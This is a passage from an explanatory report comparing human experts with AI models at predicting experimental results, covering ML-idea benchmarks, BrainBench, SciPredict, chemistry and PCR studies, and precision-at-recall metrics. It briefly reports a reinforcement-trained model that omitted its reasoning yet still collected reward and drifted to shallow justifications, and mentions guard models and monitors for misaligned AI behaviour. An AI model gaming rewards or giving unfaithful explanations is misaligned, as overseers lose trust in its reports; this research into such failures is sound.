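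The system also had much more preparation for this task. It had trained on 6,000 pairs with the correct answers, and it read summaries of whole papers before each choice. Wen and colleagues don't describe any practice pairs or feedback for the experts, and nine minutes isn't enough to read much of the literature. The result shows that a trained system can beat experts who make quick judgements on an unfamiliar test, but not what the same experts could do with a day per pair or after seeing how a few hundred earlier predictions turned out.

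The experts also agreed with each other less than it may seem. On average, an expert's answer matched the majority's answer 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so some agreement is automatic. Five people tossing coins would split 5–0 in 1/16 of cases, 4–1 in 5/16 and 3–2 in 10/16, and would match their own majority

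(1/16 × 100%) + (5/16 × 80%) + (10/16 × 60%) ≈ 69%

of the time. The experts were only about six points above that. This helps to explain why the vote did so badly. A majority vote improves on its members when each of them is right more often than not and they make different mistakes, and there is little sign here that most of the experts were picking up on the same useful information.

The 45 pairs were probably harder than the rest of the test set. A system that is right 77% of the time would get 29 or fewer of 45 randomly sampled pairs right only about 4% of the time. Wen and colleagues call these pairs "challenging" in their introduction, but their description of the method mentions only sampling by topic. Language processing may be harder to predict than the other fields. Nobody knows how experts would do on the full test set, and the sample is too small to estimate the system's lead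 precisely.

### Predicting results that nobody had published

A model might do well on published ideas because it had been exposed to some information about their results, so Wen and colleagues also tested the system on ideas whose results had never been public. They tested for superficial cues as well, such as the length of a description, and found the system mostly robust to them.

For this test, Wen and colleagues used 35 prompting ideas from the project by Si and colleagues, in which researchers carried out ideas written by an AI agent or by other researchers. They paired each idea with the baseline method it was supposed to beat and removed ties, leaving 33 pairs. The system picked the winner in 21 of them (63.6%).

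This test is the closest to a real decision, because a research group usually wants to know whether a new idea will beat what it already has. However, 21 out of 33 correct is weak evidence, since random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. Wen and colleagues also don't report how many of the new ideas beat their baselines. If 21 of them failed to, always picking the baseline would have matched the system's score. No experts judged these pairs, so the test can't show whether the system predicts unpublished results better than people do.

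### A smaller model trained on leaderboards

Mule and colleagues wanted to know whether a much smaller model could learn the same skill. They took their data from Papers with Code, a website that collected published benchmark results in public rankings called leaderboards. This gave them 11,488 pairs, and they kept 869 of those for testing.

Their labels differ from those of Wen and colleagues in two ways. Each pair has a winner on one particular benchmark, and the winner can change from one benchmark to another, so the model has to predict where an idea will work, not just whether it wins overall. The methods in a pair can also come from different papers. This makes many more pairs available, but one method may have won because its team used a larger model or better settings, a problem Wen and colleagues had tried to avoid.

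Mule and colleagues also left out pairs of ideas with nearly equal scores. They measured the gap between two ideas in standard deviations of the scores on that leaderboard, and kept only pairs with a gap of roughly one, two or three. The fine-tuned model picked the better idea in 70.9% of the pairs with the smallest gap and about 85% of the pairs in the other two groups. Leaving out near-ties makes the test easier, but it's reasonable for setting priorities because picking the wrong one of two nearly equal ideas does little harm.

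Overall, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 77.1%, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. Showing GPT-5 three solved examples didn't help. So among models available in 2025, a small one with relevant training did better than a much larger one without it. Neither study tested anything newer than GPT-5, and more recent models may need less task-specific training.

The 77.1% doesn't show that the model can predict future results. Mule and colleagues put no idea in both the training set and the test set, but the two sets cover the same years. The model could therefore have learned which kinds of method were winning in a given period and used this to judge other methods from that period. Someone choosing experiments today can't train a model on next year's results.

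A harder test used 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, with results published from 2024 onwards. The fine-tuned model scored 45.7%, the best version scored 49.1%, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The models were consistent on roughly 80% of these comparisons, so their ordinary accuracy would be between about 54% and 59%. The fields were new, the results were more recent, and near-ties were included again, so it's hard to tell which change caused the drop. But the result suggests that a group working on a new kind of problem shouldn't expect anything close to 77%.

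Mule and colleagues also had more success than Wen and colleagues in training a model that writes out its reasoning. They first trained it on a small number of written explanations, some taken from papers that explain why one method beat another. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for each correct choice and for using the right format. These versions scored around 71%, about six points below the version that only gave an answer.

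The explanations aren't always useful. When Mule and colleagues skipped the initial training on explanations, the model learned to omit its reasoning and still received most of the reward. Another version gradually shifted to shallow justifications, such as choosing an idea because it was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. So a correct choice with a plausible explanation isn't evidence that the model made the choice for that reason.

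Finding the best idea in a longer list is more relevant to setting priorities than choosing between two. Mule and colleagues tested this by comparing every pair of ideas on a leaderboard and ranking the ideas by their number of wins. The best fine-tuned version put the true winner first on 51% of the leaderboards from its own field, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-5. A model that gets more than 70% of pairs right can therefore still miss the best idea about half the time. These figures are somewhat generous, because ideas with the same number of wins share a rank.

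Two language-processing experts helped to check the data, but Mule and colleagues report no human predictions on any of the pairs. The only link to expert performance is indirect, through a test set shared by Wen and colleagues, which Mule and colleagues count as 1,750 pairs rather than 1,585. The best small model scored 67.5% on that set without further training or a search tool. Mule and colleagues compare this with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 had scored 77.0%. They don't give a separate score for the 45 pairs in that set that experts had judged, so we don't know whether the small model would have beaten the experts.

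## What did comparisons in the laboratory sciences find?

Researchers in neuroscience, chemistry and biology have compared experts with models. Some asked both to predict the results of completed experiments. Others used a model to propose or screen new reactions, then ran them in the laboratory. Models clearly beat neuroscientists at telling a study's real result from a false one, but did only about as well as experts on harder questions about newer studies. In one chemistry study, the model's proposed reactions worked more often than the chemists'.

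### Telling a real result from an altered one

BrainBench tests whether people and language models can predict the results of neuroscience studies. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built it from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each abstract, they made a second version with a different result. Neuroscientists on the team altered 200 abstracts and GPT-4 altered another 100.

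The altered abstracts kept the original background and methods and changed as little as possible in the results, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. If a change contradicted a later sentence, that sentence had to change too, so that the abstract still made sense even though it was now wrong about the brain.

The human baseline was 171 neuroscientists with an average of 10 years' experience, about 40% of them students. Each saw nine pairs of abstracts and picked the version they thought was real. The neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time on the 200 pairs that people had written. Their accuracy rose only to 66.2% when Luo and colleagues kept just the answers with the top 20% of self-rated expertise. The 15 language models averaged 81.4%, and all of them beat the experts.

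A panel of experts would probably have done better than individuals. If five experts were each right 63.4% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 74% of the time. That is still below the models' average, and real experts tend to share some mistakes.

The models didn't answer in words. Luo and colleagues calculated each abstract's perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a model. For an abstract of *t* tokens (words or parts of words), it is

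PPL = exp(−(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | all earlier tokens))

where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. This calculation requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so Luo and colleagues used open models from 2022 and 2023, such as Meta's Llama 2. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. All of them did much worse when given only the sentences containing the altered results, so they must have been using the background and methods as well.

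Luo and colleagues then trained one of the small models, Mistral 7B, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. This raised its accuracy by 3%, or five or six more correct answers out of 200. Their significance test compared the perplexity of the real abstracts before and after training, so it shows that the model got better at predicting neuroscience text, but not that the extra correct answers were more than luck. The training also used ordinary papers rather than pairs with the right answer marked, so the result is weak evidence of how much a model could gain from labelled examples, which added about 25 points in the study by Wen and colleagues.

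Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) later found that models trained on scientific text written backwards also excelled on BrainBench. A high score shows that a model has learned the regularities in neuroscience papers, which may not be the understanding a scientist uses to plan an experiment.

Recognising a real result is a different task from choosing which experiment to run. BrainBench test-takers see two possible results and know that one is right, but a researcher planning an experiment has to work out the possible results first. Every study in the test had also been published, so the test included few or no worthless experiments to reject.

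A predictable result is often a reason not to run an experiment, because by Lindley's measure the experiment would yield little information. Luo and colleagues similarly note that a result might be only an incremental advance if a model predicted it with high confidence. A group could therefore use a model's predictions to find experiments whose results are uncertain.

### Combining experts and models by confidence

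How difficult a pair was for experts correlated only weakly with how difficult it was for a model (0.15 on average, compared with 0.75 between two models). Experts might therefore catch some of a model's mistakes even if they make more mistakes themselves.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested this on the 100 pairs that GPT-4 had written, using 503 judgements that the neuroscientists had already made. They combined one expert's answer with one model's answer using logistic regression:

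*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β_H *x*_H + β_M *x*_M)))

Here *p* is the probability that the first abstract is the real one. The expert's confidence, *x*_H, is positive if the expert picked the first abstract and negative if they picked the second. The model's confidence, *x*_M, has the same sign rule, and its size is the difference in perplexity between the two abstracts. Yáñez and colleagues estimated the weights β from all the other pairs, so a more accurate and better-calibrated judge gets more weight. When the expert and the model disagree, the combined judgement usually follows the one with the greater weighted confidence.

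Yáñez and colleagues tried every possible team drawn from one expert and three versions of Llama 2. Adding the expert improved all seven teams that contained only models. Pairing a model with an expert also worked better than pairing it with another model. But when they combined the judges' choices without considering how confident each judge was, teams with an expert no longer reliably beat teams without one.

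The researchers deliberately chose conditions in which an expert could help. The models were not the best performers on BrainBench, and the experts trailed them by less on GPT-4's pairs than on the others. The study shows that a somewhat weaker judge can improve a stronger one, but not that neuroscientists would add anything to a much better model. To use this method to prioritise experiments, a group would also need a record of past judgements and outcomes to estimate the weights.

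### Predicting the results of newer experiments

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, set a harder test for more recent models. They wrote 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, all from studies published after March 31, 2025. Each question describes the set-up and the measurements and asks what the researchers found. One, for example, asks how the temperature and flow of a beam of cold rubidium atoms change when the trap that produces it gets more power. (The flow increases, while the temperature hardly changes.)

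About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, 32% ask for a written answer and 28% ask for a number within a range experts considered acceptable. The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could not search the web. They answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%.

These scores are much lower than those on BrainBench, but guessing gets 50% on BrainBench. On SciPredict, guessing the multiple-choice questions and getting everything else wrong would score roughly 10% to 13%. When Sehwag and colleagues rewrote the multiple-choice questions without the options, nearly all the models did worse. BrainBench also gives options, so it is probably easier than predicting a result from scratch, which is closer to what researchers have to do.

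The best model's lead over the experts is weak evidence that it predicts better. The experts scored 9% in chemistry, 23% in biology and 26% in physics. These scores are consistent with one expert answer per question and 82 correct answers out of 405. Chance could easily have moved the experts' overall score by four points in either direction, and the model that led them by about six points was the best of 15 models.

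The experts may also have been working outside their fields. About three quarters had doctorates. Sehwag and colleagues say they matched each question to specialists in its subfield, but their list of the experts' backgrounds includes zoology for questions on optics and particle physics, and oceanography for questions on genetics. A closer match might have raised the experts' score.

The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. Experts and models both rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts were right on about 5% of the questions they rated 1 and about 80% of those they rated 5. The models were right about 20% of the time, whatever rating they gave.

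Experts' ability to tell which results they can predict could help a group set priorities even if the experts are no better than a model at predicting results. When experts are confident of a result, the group could skip the experiment or run only a quick check, and spend the money on an experiment with a less certain result. The savings would be limited, because the experts' overall accuracy was 20%, so they can't have given the top rating to more than about a fifth of the questions. The models were also more accurate on questions that experts rated as feasible, so the experts' ratings could help a group decide which of a model's predictions to trust.

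On BrainBench, by contrast, the models were more accurate when they were more confident. One likely reason is that the two studies measured confidence differently. Luo and colleagues calculated it from the model's internal probabilities, while Sehwag and colleagues asked each model to rate its own confidence. The probabilities may contain information about a model's reliability that its self-ratings miss. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies also used very different questions.

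Sehwag and colleagues also tested whether more background would improve the models' accuracy. Facts selected by experts raised it by about 3 points on average. Most models did worse when they first generated their own background than when they had none, which suggests that they had trouble selecting relevant facts.

### Running the reactions that chemists and a model proposed

Predictions help with prioritising only if they lead to better experiments. In 2016, Paul Raccuglia, Alexander Norquist and colleagues at Haverford College tested whether a model's predictions did so by running reactions proposed by the model and by chemists. They were trying to grow crystals of templated vanadium selenites, which are solids made of vanadium, selenium, oxygen and an organic ingredient.

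According to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*, the team compiled nearly 4,000 reactions from a decade of work in Norquist's laboratory, including many unpublished failures. They described each reaction by almost 300 properties and trained a support vector machine, a method that looks for a boundary between successes and failures. The team then tried the conditions the model recommended for new combinations of ingredients. Crystals formed in 89% of the reactions the model recommended, compared with 78% of those the researchers recommended.

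The new reactions used 34 organic ingredients that the laboratory had never tested. ChemistryViews reports that the model's success rate didn't depend on how similar these were to the ingredients it was trained on. The human baseline was fairly small, as Fierce Biotech's *machine learning tool mines lab notebooks for lessons from failed reactions* describes researchers with a combined 10 years of experience with these materials.

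This is a much better test of prioritising than BrainBench, because the experiments were new and the labels were actual outcomes. The model cut the failure rate from 22% to 11%. How convincing this is depends on the number of reactions. An 11-point gap could easily be due to chance with 50 reactions in each group, but would be hard to attribute to chance with 200.

The success rate is also a form of precision, and a predictor can raise it by choosing safe reactions. Success here meant only that crystals formed, so a group looking for unusual materials might reasonably prefer bolder proposals, even if more of them failed. The team also learned from the model by turning it into a decision tree, which gave them three new hypotheses about which conditions suit which ingredients.

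Later work at Haverford found a drawback to learning from laboratory notebooks. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (2019) examined 557 reactions that three students had run over three years to make related compounds, vanadium borates. The students ran almost all of these reactions at the same acidity, pH 8. A model trained on such records can't learn much about what happens at any other pH.

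The Haverford team also ran randomly chosen experiments. Norquist says in SwissCognitive's *human biases cause problems for machines trying to learn chemistry* (2019) that unpopular ingredients worked just as well as popular ones. A model trained on the random experiments predicted new reactions better than one trained on the chemists' usual choices. This is the selective labels problem again, and it suggests that a group training its own model should spend part of its budget on experiments its experts would not have picked.

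### Success rate and prediction accuracy

A study of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a standard way to copy a stretch of DNA, shows how using two different measures can make a comparison go wrong. In *Optimizing polymerase chain reaction (PCR) using machine learning*, Cordaro, Kavran and colleagues (2021) collected 290 reactions from 16 researchers in six laboratories. Of these, 55% produced only the intended DNA. The success rate rises to 63% if it includes reactions that also made unwanted products.

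Cordaro and colleagues then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It correctly predicted the outcome of 81% of the reactions that weren't in its training data. They describe this as a 26% improvement over the researchers' accuracy, but the 55% is the share of the researchers' reactions that worked. It would equal the researchers' prediction accuracy only if they had expected every reaction to succeed, and the study doesn't report asking them whether they did.

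The difference matters because a model can be accurate by correctly predicting failures, which doesn't produce any DNA. For example, a model might make 19 mistakes in predicting the outcomes of 100 reactions, of which 55 would work. If a laboratory runs only the reactions that the model predicts will work, its success rate depends on how many of the mistakes are failures predicted to work and how many are successes predicted to fail.

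| The model's 19 mistakes | Reactions run | Successes | Success rate | Good reactions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are failures it expected to work | 74 | 55 | 74% | 0 |
| 7 are failures it expected to work, 12 are successes it expected to fail | 50 | 43 | 86% | 12 |
| All are successes it expected to fail | 36 | 36 | 100% | 19 |

The model has an accuracy of 81% in every row. The middle row is closest to the real model because its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) matches the 82% that Cordaro and colleagues report. In that row, the laboratory's success rate would rise from 55% to about 86%, but it would run only half the reactions and get 43 successes instead of 55. It would have to redesign the rejected reactions or do without them.

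Even the 81% may be too high for new work. The 290 reactions used only 109 different pairs of primers (short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts). Cordaro and colleagues don't say that they kept reactions with the same primers together when they split the data, so the model may have been tested on primers it had already seen. They also suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect differences between researchers rather than between reactions.

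A second experiment allows a fairer comparison. Four of the same researchers designed new reactions, saw the model's predictions before deciding whether to run them, and ran 39.

| | Worked | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted success | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Model predicted failure | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 33 | 6 | 39 |

The success rate was 33 out of 39, or 84.6%, compared with 55% on the same measure in the first set. But there was no control group working without the model, and the researchers chose not to run another 13 reactions they had designed, 11 of which the model predicted would fail. If all 13 had been run and failed, the success rate would have been 63%, not far above 55%. The researchers redesigned three of the 39 after the model predicted failure, and it still predicted that all three would fail. The higher success rate therefore came mostly from skipping bad reactions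 or from better initial designs, rather than from using the model to fix designs.

Prediction accuracy can also be compared fairly on these 39 reactions. The model was right about 37 of them (94.9%), while someone who expected every reaction to work would have been right about 33 (84.6%). This reduces the model's lead from 26 percentage points to about 10. The model was good at predicting which reactions would fail, but the researchers might have predicted some of those failures too. In a better test, they would predict each outcome before seeing the model's answer.

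*PrimerCast*, a later PCR study, trained a model on far more data: 50,760 combinations of primers and viral targets. The model consistently beat earlier models and the rule-based tools that laboratories commonly use. These results make it a stronger candidate for screening primers, but they don't show that it would beat an experienced researcher.

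## What does precision at a given recall show, and what do other metrics show?

An expert who says yes or no to each candidate experiment has one precision and one recall. A model usually gives each candidate a score, so researchers can choose the cut-off between yes and no, and each cut-off gives one point on a curve of precision against recall. To measure precision at a given recall, researchers set the model's cut-off so that it finds the same share of the worthwhile candidates as the expert did, then compare the two precisions.

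### Setting the model's cut-off to the expert's recall

In the earlier pool of 200 candidates, the expert's 30 picks included 12 of the 20 worthwhile ones. Suppose a model ranks all 200 and a group works down the list.

| Candidates taken from the top | Worthwhile ones found | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 35% | 70% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 60% | 4.4% |
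| 30 | 14 | 70% | 47% | 8.9% |
| 60 | 17 | 85% | 28% | 24% |
| 200 | 20 | 100% | 10% | 100% |

The comparison starts from the expert's recall, which is 12 of the 20 worthwhile experiments. Going down the model's list, the group reaches the twelfth worthwhile experiment after 20 picks. At that recall, the model's precision is 12 out of 20 picks, or 60%, and the expert's is 12 out of 30, or 40%. The model therefore finds as many worthwhile experiments as the expert, though not necessarily the same ones, with ten fewer tests.

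Unless recall is matched, a predictor can get high precision by selecting very few cases. Some guard models, which flag unsafe behaviour by AI systems, do this. *HazardAuditor* (2026) reports that everything ShieldGemma-27B flagged on one benchmark was unsafe, but that it flagged only 1% of the unsafe cases. Qwen3-Guard had 100% precision and 10.8% recall on another benchmark. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, recommends reading precision together with recall for this reason.

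The required recall can also come from the purpose of the work instead of from an expert. *SESR-Eval* (2025) tests language models at screening papers for literature reviews. Missing a relevant paper is harder to correct than giving a person an irrelevant one to read, so the target is recall above 95% with precision around 50%. As the cut-off became stricter, precision rose from 12% to the target of 50%, but recall fell from 100% to 23%.

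Researchers can hold something other than recall equal when they compare a model with an expert, and the size of the model's advantage depends on what they choose. If the model in the example picks 30 candidates, as the expert did, it finds 14 worthwhile ones to the expert's 12, so its precision is 1.17 times the expert's, compared with 1.5 times at equal recall. The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* describes a study that compared an AI system with radiologists in two ways. At the radiologists' false alarm rate, the system detected 6.8% more of the significant cancers. At their recall, it raised 50.4% fewer false alarms, which sounds much more impressive although the system and the radiologists are the same.

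The best method can also change with the threshold. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compares ways of detecting misaligned behaviour by their recall at a fixed false alarm rate. Some combine a guard model with measures of how unusual a text is. At a 0.5% false alarm rate, the best method used perplexity as that measure and had a recall of 36.0%. At 1%, the best method used two such measures and reached 44.8%. At 2%, the best method combined a guard model with Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far an input is from familiar data, and reached 56.3%. A group that expects to be stricter or more lenient than the expert in a study should therefore look at the whole curve.

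### How the base rate changes precision

Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate (also called the false-positive rate). In a pool of *N* candidates, *bN* are worth running and the predictor picks *rbN* of them. It also picks *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of the others. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and *N* cancels out:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

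The expert and the model both have 60% recall, but the expert's false alarm rate is 10% and the model's is 4.4%. In the next table, these rates stay fixed and only the base rate changes.

| Base rate | Expert's precision | Model's precision | Ratio | Tests saved per 200 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 12% | 2.1 | 11 |
| 10% | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 86% | 93% | 1.09 | 6 |

The model is equally good in every row, but its lead in precision over the expert shrinks at a base rate of 50% because there are fewer bad candidates to avoid and even the expert rarely picks one. A claim that a model is "1.5 times as precise" therefore means little without the base rate.

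Odds make it easier to compare results from different pools. The formula above gives

precision / (1 − precision) = (*b* / (1 − *b*)) × (*r* / *f*)

so at equal recall, the model's odds of picking well are always 10/4.4, or 2.25 times, the expert's. If a study reports both false alarm rates, readers can work out what the precisions would be at their own base rate.

Two studies of radiologists show how much the base rate can affect precision. In *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI*, 86.5% of the patients had significant cancer. The radiologists raised false alarms for 79% of the patients without it, yet their precision was 88.7%. Flagging every patient would have given a precision of 86.5%. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, only 26% of the patients had significant cancer. The radiologists raised false alarms for 27% of the others, but their precision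 was only 53% to 54%. With the first study's false alarm rate, it would have been about 30%.

That last calculation assumes that recall and the false alarm rate stay the same when the base rate changes, which may not be true. For example, a research group could raise its base rate by throwing out the obviously bad ideas first. The remaining bad ideas would be harder to recognise, so both the expert and the model would probably have higher false alarm rates.

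### Why averaging the experts misleads

Experts differ in how strict they are, and averaging their results can make a model look better than experts who are just as skilled. Suppose two experts and a model all have the same ability, described by the curve

recall = √*f*

A strict expert has a false alarm rate of 1% and a recall of 10%, while a lenient one has a false alarm rate of 49% and a recall of 70%. Both are on the model's curve. Their average is a false alarm rate of 25% and a recall of 40%, but the model's recall at that false alarm rate is 50%. The model's recall therefore appears ten percentage points higher than the experts', even though the model is no better than either expert.

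The same thing can happen with precision at a given recall. At a base rate of 10% and a recall of 40%, the averaged expert has a precision of 15%. The model has a false alarm rate of 16% and a precision of 22%, so it seems about 1.4 times as precise.

Averaging the two experts' precisions instead produces the opposite error. The strict expert's precision is 53% and the lenient expert's is 14%, for an average of 33%. The experts then appear better than the model, whose precision is 22%, even though the experts and the model are equally skilled.

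Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, argue that this problem has affected much of the research comparing doctors with AI. They cite a review in which at least 70% of such publications used simple averages of recall, specificity (1 minus the false alarm rate) or figures derived from them. They instead fit a summary curve through all the doctors' operating points and compare the area under it with the area under the model's curve. The area under each curve equals pairwise accuracy.

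Oakden-Rayner and Palmer reanalysed a study by Esteva and colleagues in which a model seemed to classify skin lesions better than the average of 22 dermatologists. Only four of the 22 were worse than that average point. The area under the dermatologists' summary curve was 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the model. This is good evidence that averaging hid the dermatologists' skill, but weaker evidence that they were better than the model. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read the dermatologists' results off a published graph, and the area under a fitted curve depends partly on the shape it is assumed to have where there are no data.

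Averaging may also explain part of the AI system's lead in the prostate study, which used the radiologists' mean operating point. A second comparison, on 1,000 cases, compared the same system with the readings radiologists had made in routine practice. According to The ASCO Post, at the same recall of 96.1%, the system's specificity was 68.9% and the radiologists' was 69.0%, and the study did not confirm that the system was no worse than the radiologists. But these radiologists may also have known more about their patients.

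An average can still be the right measure of current practice. If a group sends each proposal to whichever of the two experts is free, it will get a recall of 40% with 25% false alarms, and the model would do better. But the group could get the same benefit by asking its experts to be equally strict.

The simplest way to compare skill is to match the model to each expert separately and then summarise the differences. In the example, the model would tie with both experts. A summary curve is useful when there are many experts. A study with few experts could ask them to rate or rank the candidates, so that each expert has a curve too. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer object to such ratings in medicine when doctors normally just say whether a disease is present. Their objection matters less for research proposals, which reviewers often score anyway. Another option is to have everyone pick the same number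 of candidates, so that no expert can be stricter than another.

### Choosing the cut-off before the test

Researchers should fix the model's cut-off before they see the test data. Otherwise they can try many cut-offs and report the one with the best score, which will be partly due to luck. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this effect for a depression questionnaire by simulating studies of different sizes. Studies that chose their best cut-off from 100 participants overestimated recall by 6.4 percentage points on average. The average overestimate was 2.2 points with 500 participants and 1.8 with 1,000.

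Leaving every model at its default cut-off avoids this problem, but some models may have a more suitable default than others. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a guard with a recall of 89.5% and a precision of only 54.1% in one test. The researchers tried tuning its cut-off on separate development data, but left all models untuned in their main comparison to keep it fair. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), two fine-tuned guards did best with a cut-off of around 0.1, far from the usual 0.5. Tuning every model by the same rule on development data would be fairer than leaving them all at their defaults.

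Comparing precision at the expert's recall means first having the expert and the model judge a separate set of candidates. The researchers set the model's cut-off to match the expert's recall on that set, then use the same cut-off in the test. The two recalls will rarely match exactly in the test. Even if the model's true recall is 60%, it has only about an 18% chance of finding exactly 12 of 20 worthwhile candidates. The study should therefore report both recalls along with the precisions, and preferably the whole precision-recall curve. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* also recommends that researchers say whether they set their cut-offs in advance or explored them afterwards, and why they chose them.

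Matching recall on the test data, as in the example of 200 candidates, is less open to abuse than searching for the best cut-off, because the expert's choices determine where to stop. But a group could not do this in practice, since it doesn't know which candidates are worthwhile until it has run them. Matching also gives the model a small advantage, because the count always stops right after a success. A random ranking of the 200 candidates would average about 11% precision at its twelfth success, slightly above the base rate of 10%, and about 26% at its first. Matching is therefore unreliable when the expert found only one or two worthwhile candidates.

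### SynthNN against 20 materials experts

A comparison in materials science shows how to read a claim about precision. In *Predicting the synthesizability of crystalline inorganic materials* (2023), Antoniuk, Cheon and colleagues trained a model called SynthNN to judge from a chemical formula whether chemists could make the material. They then gave SynthNN and 20 experts a quiz with 100 formulas, nine for materials that chemists had already made and 91 generated by a program. Each expert picked the nine they thought were real, and SynthNN's answer was the nine it scored highest.

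| Predictor | Correct picks out of 9 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess, on average | 0.8 | 9% | 9% |
| Best expert | 4 | 44% | 44% |
| SynthNN | 6 | 67% | 67% |

Precision and recall are equal here because each predictor picked nine formulas and there were nine to find. The study's claim of "1.5× higher precision" comes from dividing the model's six correct picks by the best expert's four. This ratio compares the predictors at an equal number of picks, not at equal recall.

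The quiz results limit what SynthNN's precision could have been at the best expert's recall, which was four real materials. SynthNN made six correct picks and three wrong ones, so it must have found its fourth real material between its fourth and seventh picks. Its precision at that point was therefore between 57% and 100%, or 1.3 to 2.25 times the expert's 44%.

The comparison also depends on which expert is used. An earlier conference summary by Antoniuk and colleagues reports that SynthNN had 3.6 times the precision of the experts, apparently meaning the average expert. If that figure comes from the same quiz, the average expert found about 1.7 of the nine materials, roughly twice as many as random guessing would find.

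SynthNN averaged 5.84 on 267 other quizzes of the same kind, so its score of six was not just luck. But the experts took only one quiz, so their scores are less certain, and the best of the 20 probably had some luck. SynthNN had also trained on many formulas from the program that produced the 91 false ones. That program chose the proportions of the elements at random, which often gives formulas that no chemist would consider. So the quiz shows that SynthNN is much better than the experts at telling real materials from these artificial ones, but not how well it would choose among materials chemists are seriously thinking of making.

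The same study does compare precision at equal recall, but between SynthNN and another computational method rather than experts. That method predicts whether a material would be stable, using a second model trained on quantum-mechanical calculations. The test had 20 artificial formulas for every real one. At a recall of 69%, SynthNN had a precision of 46.6% and the stability method 6.8%, a ratio of about 7. The formula above gives false alarm rates of about 4% for SynthNN and 47% for the stability method. If half the formulas had been real, the precisions would have been about 95% and 59%, and the ratio only 1.6.

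The lead also depends on which candidates are in the pool. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), which used different materials, SynthNN had a precision of 42.8% at a recall of 82.3%, while a simple stability rule had a precision of 53.4% at a recall of 79.7%. SynthNN found about 3% more real materials than the rule but raised nearly 60% more false alarms.

### Which metric suits which decision

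| Decision | Suitable metric |
|---|---|
| Find a required share of the worthwhile candidates with few tests | Precision at recall |
| Fill a fixed number of places | Precision in the top *k* |
| Choose between two candidates | Pairwise accuracy |
| Use the chance of success in a calculation | Brier score |
| Spend a budget on experiments that differ in cost or value | Value gained per unit of budget |

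Precision in the top *k* is the share of the first *k* candidates on a list that are worth running. It suits a group with a fixed capacity, such as enough staff for ten projects. *GUIDE* (2025), for example, reports precision in the top 5% and top 30% for models that rank research ideas. The fine-tuned GUIDE-7B beat the larger DeepSeek-R1 by 74% to 70% in the top 5%, but only by 52.3% to 51% in the top 30%. Precision can't reach 100% when *k* is larger than the number of worthwhile candidates. The pool of 200 has only 20 worthwhile candidates, so even a perfect model would score 67% in its top 30.

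Pairwise accuracy suits a decision between two ideas, as in Wen and colleagues' task. For a long list, it can hide differences that matter. Suppose one model puts ten of the 20 worthwhile candidates at the top of the list, another puts 90 of the 180 bad candidates at the bottom, and each orders the rest at random. Both have a pairwise accuracy of 75%. If a group runs the top ten, it gets ten worthwhile experiments from the first model and about two from the second. But to find all 20, it would need about 184 tests on average with the first model and 106 with the second. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise the area under the curve for averaging over cut-offs that no screening programme would use.

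Pairwise accuracy is also unfair to experts who only say yes or no. The expert in the pool scored only 75%, partly because ties counted as half right. The model's full ranking would score about 87%, if the order within each band of the first table is random. If the model also had to say yes or no, and said yes to 20, it would score 78%. So about nine points of its 12-point lead come from giving a full ranking instead of a yes or no.

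As of October 2026, no comparison of experts and models in AI safety research appears to have reported precision at a given recall. The pairwise labels that Baig and colleagues collected can't be used to calculate precision, because they don't show whether either proposal is worth running. The safety monitors described earlier were evaluated by recall at fixed false alarm rates, but they detect bad behaviour rather than choose experiments, and the comparison is between automatic methods. To measure precision at a given recall, a study would need to label each proposal separately as worth running or not, and record which ones the experts would run.

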